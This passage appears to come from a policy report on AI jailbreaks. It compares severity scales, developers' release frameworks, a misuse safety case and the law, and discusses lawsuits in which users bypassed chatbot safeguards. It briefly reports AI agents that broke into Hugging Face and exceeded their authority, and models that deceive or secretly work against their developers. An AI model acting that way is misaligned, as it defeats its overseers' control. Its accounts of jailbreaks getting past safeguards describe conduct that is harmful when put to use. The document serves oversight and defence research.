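- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting language models to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak might greatly help experienced hackers but require a jailbreaking specialist to operate.

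The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The factors that make up expected harm multiply, so adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk. If every point meant three times the risk, for example, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 27 times as risky. Addition fails only for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, because such a jailbreak isn't dangerous however convenient it is. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

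*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Getting a model to reproduce a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases that common tutorials explain, is CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is severe in itself, because the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

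This rule stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing score after the calculation. But the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes beforehand, and most of those scores are matters of judgement. The rule also makes overestimates harder to correct than underestimates. If the formula overstates the severity of a harmless jailbreak, the high rating stays, and the developer may have to tighten its safeguards again unnecessarily.

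### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover Log4Shell, when no other tool could find the flaw, the attacker would have had a way into a large part of the world's servers, and nobody would have had a fix. Capability gain would have been high, and the other three scores would have been added to it. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw in the same code today, capability gain would be 0, because every security scanner already detects it. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

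This is the right answer for an output, but it can be misleading for a technique. A jailbroken model that could find Log4Shell without having read about it might also find flaws that nobody knows about yet. Someone who tested it only on old software would see only known flaws and rate the jailbreak at zero. To measure what the technique adds, testers need to test it on code whose flaws aren't public.

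A moving baseline also means that a jailbreak can become less severe without anybody fixing it. If an open-weight model catches up in six months, a jailbreak that deserved CJS-3 in June may deserve CJS-0 by December. The lower score correctly reflects what the jailbreak adds, but the danger to the public has not gone down, because attackers can now get the same help without it. The scale measures how urgently a developer should fix a particular bypass.

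### Two other scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes of severity on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality measures whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one subject, or several subjects. Depth measures whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to material that enables severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

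The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a framework for grading jailbreaks in November. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes, two for severity and two for likelihood, which together give a rating from low to critical.

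| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
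| Subjects | Cyber | Any | Cyber |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | No number | Low to critical |

CNAS's main addition is depth. It would have prevented some of the confusion over the UK institute's result, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long agentic task is much more useful for an intrusion than one that works for a single answer, even if both unblock the same subject. The industry scales can account for this only indirectly, for example through the amount of human steering an attack needs. CNAS's axes also apply to biological and chemical weapons, where a scale based on exploits and malware is of no use. But CNAS gives no formula, so two assessors could agree on all four descriptions and still disagree about overall severity.

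The Forum gives capability gain more weight than the other scores. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others, so a jailbreak that adds little can't become critical just because it is easy and well known. A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Under the Forum's approach, developers should still deal with such jailbreaks, but through their ordinary policies.

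The top of the Forum's scale uses a different comparison. A 3 means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model without safeguards. The two comparisons agree for a leading model, because unguarded access to it is far more useful than any alternative, but they conflict for a weak one. A perfect jailbreak of a small, old model restores all of its ability, which suggests a 3, but leaves the attacker no better off than before, which is a 0. The 0 is surely right, because the Forum wants to rate only what goes beyond existing tools.

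### Scoring the Amazon finding

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score for the jailbreak that Amazon found, but their statements make it fairly easy to guess where they would differ.

Anthropic would give the jailbreak 0 for capability gain, because weaker models produced the same results, and the scoring would end at CJS-0. The administration seems to have seen the jailbreak as a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos 5. On that view, the flaws in Amazon's report were only a sample of what an attacker could get, and the capability gain might be close to the maximum. The public evidence favours Anthropic, since nobody has shown the jailbroken model doing anything that other models couldn't. But Anthropic tested only those flaws, so we don't know from its tests what would have happened if Amazon's researchers had pointed the model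 at harder targets.

They would probably also disagree about breadth. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but it worked on a number of vulnerabilities, so it would score above 0 if the same technique found them all. A technique that makes a model look for flaws in any code an attacker supplies is narrow because it unblocks one kind of task, but the attacker could use it on thousands of programs.

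Ease of weaponization should be less controversial. Techzine reports that the prompt was very simple, which suggests a high score for getting the model to respond. But turning a list of flaws into an attack would still take work, and a proof of concept for only one flaw removes little of that work.

Anthropic's draft supports two conflicting scores for the technique's discoverability. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, and Amazon reported this one privately. But a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score. Amazon's researchers found theirs within about three days of the release, and other companies may have found something similar. The second description seems to fit better, because Amazon's silence would not stop someone else from trying an equally simple prompt.

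The level therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, because the other axes count only if the gain is above 0. With even a slight gain, a simple and easily found technique scores points on those axes, and the jailbreak could move well up Anthropic's scale. The Forum's ceiling would limit this jump and would probably keep the rating low as long as the gain was small. On CNAS's axes, the finding would rank low for unlocks if Anthropic is right, and high for diffusion either way. Its depth is unknown because no one has said whether the technique would have worked throughout a long attack.

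A shared severity scale would not have settled the argument on 12 June, because each side could have chosen scores that suited it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, an outside tester that works with many of them before they release their models, but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone how quickly to respond. Governments have a reason to score findings too high, because officials will be blamed more for leaving a dangerous model online than for suspending a harmless one.

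A scale can show which test would settle the matter. An independent body could have given the same unfamiliar code to the jailbroken Fable 5, the underlying model without safeguards, and the best freely available model. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found no more than the free model, Anthropic's score of zero would be right. If it came close to the unguarded model and well ahead of the free one, the administration's alarm would be justified. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do much of this as a standing procedure, by reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variations, and testing it on models from across the industry. The government could then match its response to the result, from asking for a patch to checking users' identities or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. In June, the government went almost straight to cutting off public access.

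## Safeguards as a condition of release

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules about when they may release a model that could do serious harm. In most of them, the company chooses the abilities that worry it, such as help with biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests new models against the thresholds. If a model stays below them, the company can argue that the model is too weak to be very dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company can no longer make that argument and has to show that its safeguards will keep people from using the dangerous ability.

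A universal jailbreak therefore matters far more when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. Suppose a developer finds that its new model would give novices real help with a pathogen, but releases it anyway because classifiers block the relevant questions. If somebody then publishes a reliable way past the classifiers, the developer is in effect selling the unguarded model it had decided not to release. A narrow jailbreak leaves most of the reasons for release intact.

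### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under the framework, the company doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

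GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Astra's safeguards then had to, in OpenAI's words, "robustly prevent" malicious users from doing either of these things. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

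Outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra met that standard, because it doesn't put a number on "sufficiently" or "robustly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework sets no minimum for results such as Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests, so OpenAI could presumably also have called 85% sufficient.

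Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This policy adopts the substitution argument, and if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic made a comparable concession in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. Such pledges were close to standard in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features company policies share. Anthropic still puts classifiers on models it treats as having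 CB-1 capabilities, meaning the ability to help significantly with known chemical and biological weapons. It now relies more on published risk reports, in which it has to defend its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse. Staff are supposed to revisit the case if later evidence undermines it. FAR.AI's 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be serious evidence of that kind for a model above such a level, but would matter much less for one below it, because its release wouldn't depend on the safeguards.

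All three frameworks let the developer repair a broken safeguard while the model stays online, and developers usually do. Anthropic did this after the Amazon finding, and OpenAI did it after the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response team and retests the model against every jailbreak from earlier rounds. So in practice, developers seem to require that bypasses be difficult and short-lived rather than impossible.

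OpenAI has tightened its procedures since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this new approach. It has also begun to use safety cases, though in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many of these changes address agents that exceed their authority, but the same reviews could also stop a release because of a jailbreak.

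### Letting only some people in

A developer that doubts its model's refusals will hold can restrict who gets access to the dangerous capability. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that OpenAI later offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers in another programme, Daybreak Red, after the model found 81 new flaws in Firefox.

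How well vetting users protects against jailbreaks depends on what the public gets. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, ordinary customers could not jailbreak it because they had no access to it. The public can use Astra, though with stricter settings than vetted users have. OpenAI says its published cyber results for Astra reflect the model's performance with Daybreak Blue access, not in its default configuration. An ordinary customer who got past the refusals and classifiers might therefore reach much of the capability that vetting was meant to restrict. The same is true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model.

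With a shared model, vetting supplements refusals but can't replace them. It makes strict refusals easier to defend, because a security tester refused by the public version can apply for approval. But OpenAI admits that its limits on Astra will stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

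Identity checks also make bans more effective against people who never apply for special access. A banned attacker might otherwise open a new account in a minute, but getting one can take weeks if each account needs a verified identity. To judge whether such delays make a release acceptable, a developer has to estimate how many attackers would put up with them.

### A misuse safety case, step by step

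In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work out how a hypothetical developer could estimate the expected harm its model adds with safeguards in place, and show that it is below a fixed amount per year. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

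The developer first estimates the harm that would happen without the model. Experts judge how many people would attempt an attack each year, how long each would keep trying, how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of time, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They then use capability tests to make the same estimate for a model without safeguards. Attackers with that model would need less time to reach any given chance of success.

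Next, a red team measures how much the safeguards reduce the time saved. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need. The red-teamers can take the requests in any order, phrase them however they like and use anything a novice could buy or find, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The result is a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

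Account bans need to be tested separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on how long a second team takes to get around identity checks and open a new account.

The red team's incentives matter because a lazy team makes weak safeguards look strong. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer.

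The developer can then combine the estimates:

added harm per year = attempts × damage per success × (average chance of success with the guarded model − average chance without any model)

The averages cover all attackers, from those who quit after a few weeks to those who persist for years. In the formula, safeguards delay attackers. An attacker who would have a given chance of success after *t* months with the unguarded model needs *t* + *E* months to reach the same chance with the guarded one, where *E* is the time they spend on evasion along the way.

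#### A small example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt a certain attack. The attack takes 24 months of work without a model and 6 months with an unguarded one. Anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. The red team's results suggest that evading the refusals and classifiers adds 3 months, and that bans add another 3. Of the people who attempt the attack, 30% would persist for 6 months, 17% for 9, 10% for 12, and 2% for 24.

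| | Months needed | Attackers who persist | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 24 | 2% | $20 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 6 | 30% | $300 million | $280 million |
| Safeguards without bans | 9 | 17% | $170 million | $150 million |
| Safeguards with bans | 12 | 10% | $100 million | $80 million |

If the developer had decided to accept no more than $100 million of added damage a year, it could release the model, but only with bans. The safeguards make the project so slow that most attackers give up, and they don't have to stop everyone.

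The conclusion depends more on some assumptions than others. If twice as many people attempted the attack, the model would add $160 million instead of $80 million. If 20% of attackers were willing to persist for 12 months, it would add $180 million. If somebody published a universal jailbreak that worked at once and never led to a ban, it would add $280 million, the same as with no safeguards.

The 5% chance of success is probably the number that matters most, because it is the hardest to know. If it were 0.5%, the unguarded model would add only $28 million, and the developer could release it without safeguards. If it were 20%, the guarded model would add $320 million, and the developer should not release it at all. Red-teaming cannot settle the figure, because it depends on how often people who have done all the work still fail.

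The proportion of harm that safeguards prevent is easier to estimate than the total harm. In the example, safeguards prevent about 71% of the added damage whether the chance of success is 0.5% or 20%, because the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success cancel out of the proportion. A developer might therefore have good reason to say that its safeguards prevent most of the added harm, but still have little idea whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

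The time needed to bypass safeguards deserves the closest attention of anything a developer can measure, because one discovery can cut it from months to nothing for everyone. The three months in the example may also be an overestimate, since experts got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, though they were far more skilled than the novices in this safety case.

#### Finding and repairing a bypass

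Clymer and colleagues don't expect the first estimate to hold for long after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working, pays outsiders who report a bypass, and updates its defences every 24 hours. If its forecast shows the risk rising above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

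To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit. Attackers still had work to do after the jailbreak appeared, so the harm arrived gradually and the developer had time to react.

In the invented example, an attacker who needs 12 months for 6 months of work is working at half speed. A jailbreak that lasts one month lets them work at full speed for that month, so they finish after 11 months instead of 12. A jailbreak that lasts six months would let a new attacker finish the project before the repair.

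This reasoning assumes that attackers ask a steady number of questions each day and gain nothing by asking more. Someone who expected a fix might ask everything at once and save the answers. That would help more with planning than with practical work, where many questions come up only when an experiment fails.

The argument is much weaker for attacks that take hours, because an intruder who needs only an afternoon will finish long before a monthly deadline or even a daily update. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. The problem is large because most universal jailbreaks that experts have recently found were for cyber requests.

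The focus on novices leaves another gap. Trained scientists seem to get more dangerous help from a model, and they would need fewer answers, so evading safeguards would slow them down less. A developer would have to make a separate case covering them, with its own estimates of their number, patience and skill.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that cautious guesses at every step could burden companies needlessly. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down its guesses. People who disagree about a release can then see whether they disagree about the safeguards or about how many people want to carry out an attack.

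### What the law requires

A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk little more than criticism, but lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to introduce penalties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

The EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Developers must test these models against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and agree to have independent experts evaluate their models in most cases. They must report a serious incident within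 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak alone doesn't count. However, the code requires a company to update its report on a model if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If those reasons depend on safeguards, a universal jailbreak would seem to meet that condition, but a narrow one usually wouldn't.

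California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on developers' own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they judge whether their safeguards work, and follow what they wrote. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

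The law's list of critical safety incidents covers injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and certain cases where a model deceives its own developer. A jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone is not on the list. But a developer whose framework promised to restrict a model after a universal jailbreak could be breaking the law if it left the model online unchanged, even if no harm followed.

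This arrangement makes promises binding, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. A court could easily tell whether a developer had broken a pledge to withdraw a model within a week, but it would struggle to decide whether risks were "sufficiently minimized". The fines are also small compared with the revenue from a leading model, so the publicity from a violation may deter companies more than the fines do.

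New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it imposes duties close to California's, except that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Like California's law, it requires a report when a critical safety incident occurs, so developers wouldn't have to report a harmless bypass. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

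#### Enforcement so far

The most prominent case against an AI developer over safeguards relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a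 problem every major lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

The suit concerns agents that acted without authority, but part of its reasoning could apply to jailbreaks. A company that advertised strong protections while it knew of a working universal jailbreak might also have misled the public. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, could pursue the same theory. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed an industry-wide investigation in September. The investigation does not establish that any company broke the law, and the commission may be more interested in rogue agents than in jailbreaks.

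In June, a jailbreak led the Commerce Department to use export controls instead of an AI safety law against Fable 5. This let it act within days, without proving that Anthropic had broken a promise or caused harm. The state laws are slower but more predictable, since a developer can read in advance what it has to report and when.

Voluntary agreements are also leading to more outside checks. In November OpenAI gave four independent organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations will mostly study whether models secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice, so their reports may reveal little about resistance to jailbreaks.

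InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a stricter rule, under which companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. California's law requires the state to show that a developer broke its own framework, whereas this proposal would require the developer to make its case before going further. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, so a developer might pass it even if experts could jailbreak its model in a few hours.

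## Lawsuits and reputation: what a bypass can cost the developer

People who were hurt, and the families of people who died, can sue a developer for damages. By July 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had guided people to kill or otherwise harm themselves. Plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In some of these cases the user had first bypassed a safeguard, which the developer can cite in its defense and the plaintiff can cite as evidence that the safeguard was inadequate.

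### How a bypass affects a claim for damages

Most of the relevant American law is state law, and judges developed much of it for cars, drugs and machinery. A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. Put in terms of a single precaution, a company should take it if:

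cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and that a new classifier would cost $4 million a year, including business lost when it blocks honest users. If the classifier would stop 60% of the misuse, it would prevent $6 million of expected damage a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out looks negligent. If jailbreaks would halve its effect, it would prevent only $3 million, less than it costs, and the developer can defend leaving it out. A developer may therefore argue in court that a determined user would have beaten a better safeguard too. The plaintiff can respond by pointing to competitors. FAR.AI's random search found cheap universal jailbreaks for some companies' models and none for others', which suggests that stronger protection was available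 and that competitors could afford it. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but lawyers on both sides argue about the numbers behind it.

The plaintiff also has to prove causation, usually by showing that the injury would not have happened without the developer's conduct. This is close to the question of uplift. If an attacker could have found the same instructions in a library, the developer can argue that the chatbot made no difference, as OpenAI did publicly after the Las Vegas explosion. A bypass helps the plaintiff slightly, because someone who works to get an answer out of a chatbot probably couldn't find it easily elsewhere.

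A plaintiff suing under strict product liability has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In California, a product can be defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. These rules cover products but generally not services, and courts haven't settled which a chatbot is. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that plaintiffs have adapted by describing harmful answers as the result of faulty design. It also cites a ruling that let claims against an upstream technology provider go forward at an early stage. A developer could therefore be sued over a jailbreak of someone else's app that runs on its model.

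Manufacturers have to allow for misuse that they could foresee. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes even though nobody is supposed to crash a car. Developers can hardly call jailbreaks in general unforeseeable when they employ red-teamers to look for them and publish the results. They have a better argument about a particular jailbreak if it took a specialist months to find. The ease of a bypass therefore matters in court as well as in a safety assessment. A simple prompt that works on the day of release is strong evidence of a bad design, stronger than a highly unusual attack would be.

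Developers can also argue that the user's act was a superseding cause, meaning a later, independent event so extraordinary that it relieves the defendant of liability. A deliberate crime often qualifies, but usually not if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can't easily blame the next burglar. Developers guard their models against biological and cyber misuse because they expect criminals to try it, so the argument is weak when a criminal bypasses those safeguards. It would be stronger if the attacker also did most of the work without the model.

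#### Whose fault, and whose injury

A developer that loses on all these points may still pay less because of the bypass. Most states reduce a plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If a California jury valued a user's injury at $10 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user for defeating a safeguard, the developer would owe $6 million.

This reduction doesn't work the same way when the user hurts somebody else. Suppose a bystander suffers $4 million in medical bills and lost income and $6 million in pain and suffering, and a California jury puts 20% of the fault on the developer and 80% on the user. Under the state's rules, the developer could owe $5.2 million: all of the medical bills and lost income, because the user probably can't pay, and 20% of the pain and suffering. The bystander also never accepted the chatbot's terms of use, so a clause against bypassing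 safeguards is no defence to the claim.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after using ChatGPT. A state lawsuit concerns her death, and his estate's federal lawsuit concerns his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

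### The uncertain protection of Section 230

Websites rarely have to pay for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields companies from liability over comments, pictures and videos on their platforms, as Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) summarises. The law covers information that somebody else provided, but not content that the company helped to create, even in part.

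Section 230's shield is hard to claim for a chatbot's answer because the company's own system produced the text. The developer can argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, in reply to words that the user chose. A jailbreak may strengthen that argument a little because the user has steered the answer more than usual. But the argument is strongest where the model contributed least. A threatening letter is still mostly the user's work if the model only corrected the spelling, whereas the model supplies the dangerous content when a user draws out an attack plan they could never have written. Section 230 would therefore mainly protect developers in the cases they have least reason to fear, where the jailbreak gave little uplift.

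Recent rulings on social media are discouraging for AI developers. In November 2025 a California judge again rejected a Section 230 defence and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Three months later another California judge tentatively refused to let TikTok use Section 230 against the state's claim that its features are addictive. Both disputes concern platform design, and plaintiffs now challenge the design of chatbots too. If Section 230 does not protect companies that display other people's videos, it should be even less likely to protect a company whose product writes the text. These decisions do not set a general rule, though, and a court in another state or a federal appeals court could disagree.

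### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of the bypass argument is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. After he died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that the chatbot gave him detailed instructions and encouragement. Their seven claims include wrongful death, design defect and failure to warn.

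OpenAI responded in November that Raine had repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety mechanisms (Storyboard18, *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, 2025). It attributed his death to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm or to "bypass any protective measures". It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months (TechCrunch, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

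The parents also say that their son got past the safeguards, but they treat this as a sign that the product was unsafe, while OpenAI treats it as his violation of the rules. Jay Edelson, the parents' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's list, because a company that writes a rule against bypassing its safeguards evidently expects people to try. A teenager in distress who keeps asking is among the easiest cases to predict. The terms of use may not help OpenAI much either, because American law generally lets minors back out of contracts.

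The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but they also help the plaintiffs. They show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and warned him, but then continued the conversation. K&L Gates notes that the claims emphasise whether such signals should have changed what the product did next. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This comparison makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that no firmer safeguard was possible, although blocking a quotation is simpler than deciding when to end a conversation with someone who may be suicidal, since an abrupt refusal could do harm.

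OpenAI may have a stronger defense on causation. The company says Raine told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that he had increased the dose of a medication that made him worse. A jury could believe all of this and still find that the chatbot contributed to his death. His parents also allege that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent, which a search engine would not have done, so their case doesn't rest only on information he could have found elsewhere.

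Blaming a teenager who died may be sound legal strategy, but it is very bad publicity, and OpenAI was gentler in public than in court. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) offers sympathy to his family and says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, but it doesn't repeat the argument that he bypassed the safeguards.

#### Where the case stands

The courts may not settle this argument for years. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI and stayed all of them until a trial judge was assigned, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, so a decision about one user's bypass could affect many other cases. Lanier Law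 Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later put the group at 19 suits, and in July the judge was still deciding how to proceed.

A newer suit criticises OpenAI for safeguards that users can override by design. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she would come off her seizure medication. Her parents point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, under which no user can override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). On this theory, the parents don't have to prove a jailbreak, because OpenAI chose to let users change the limit. OpenAI had not answered in court when the suit was reported. A strict ban on medical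 advice would deprive many people of help that they can use safely.

### Violence planned with a chatbot

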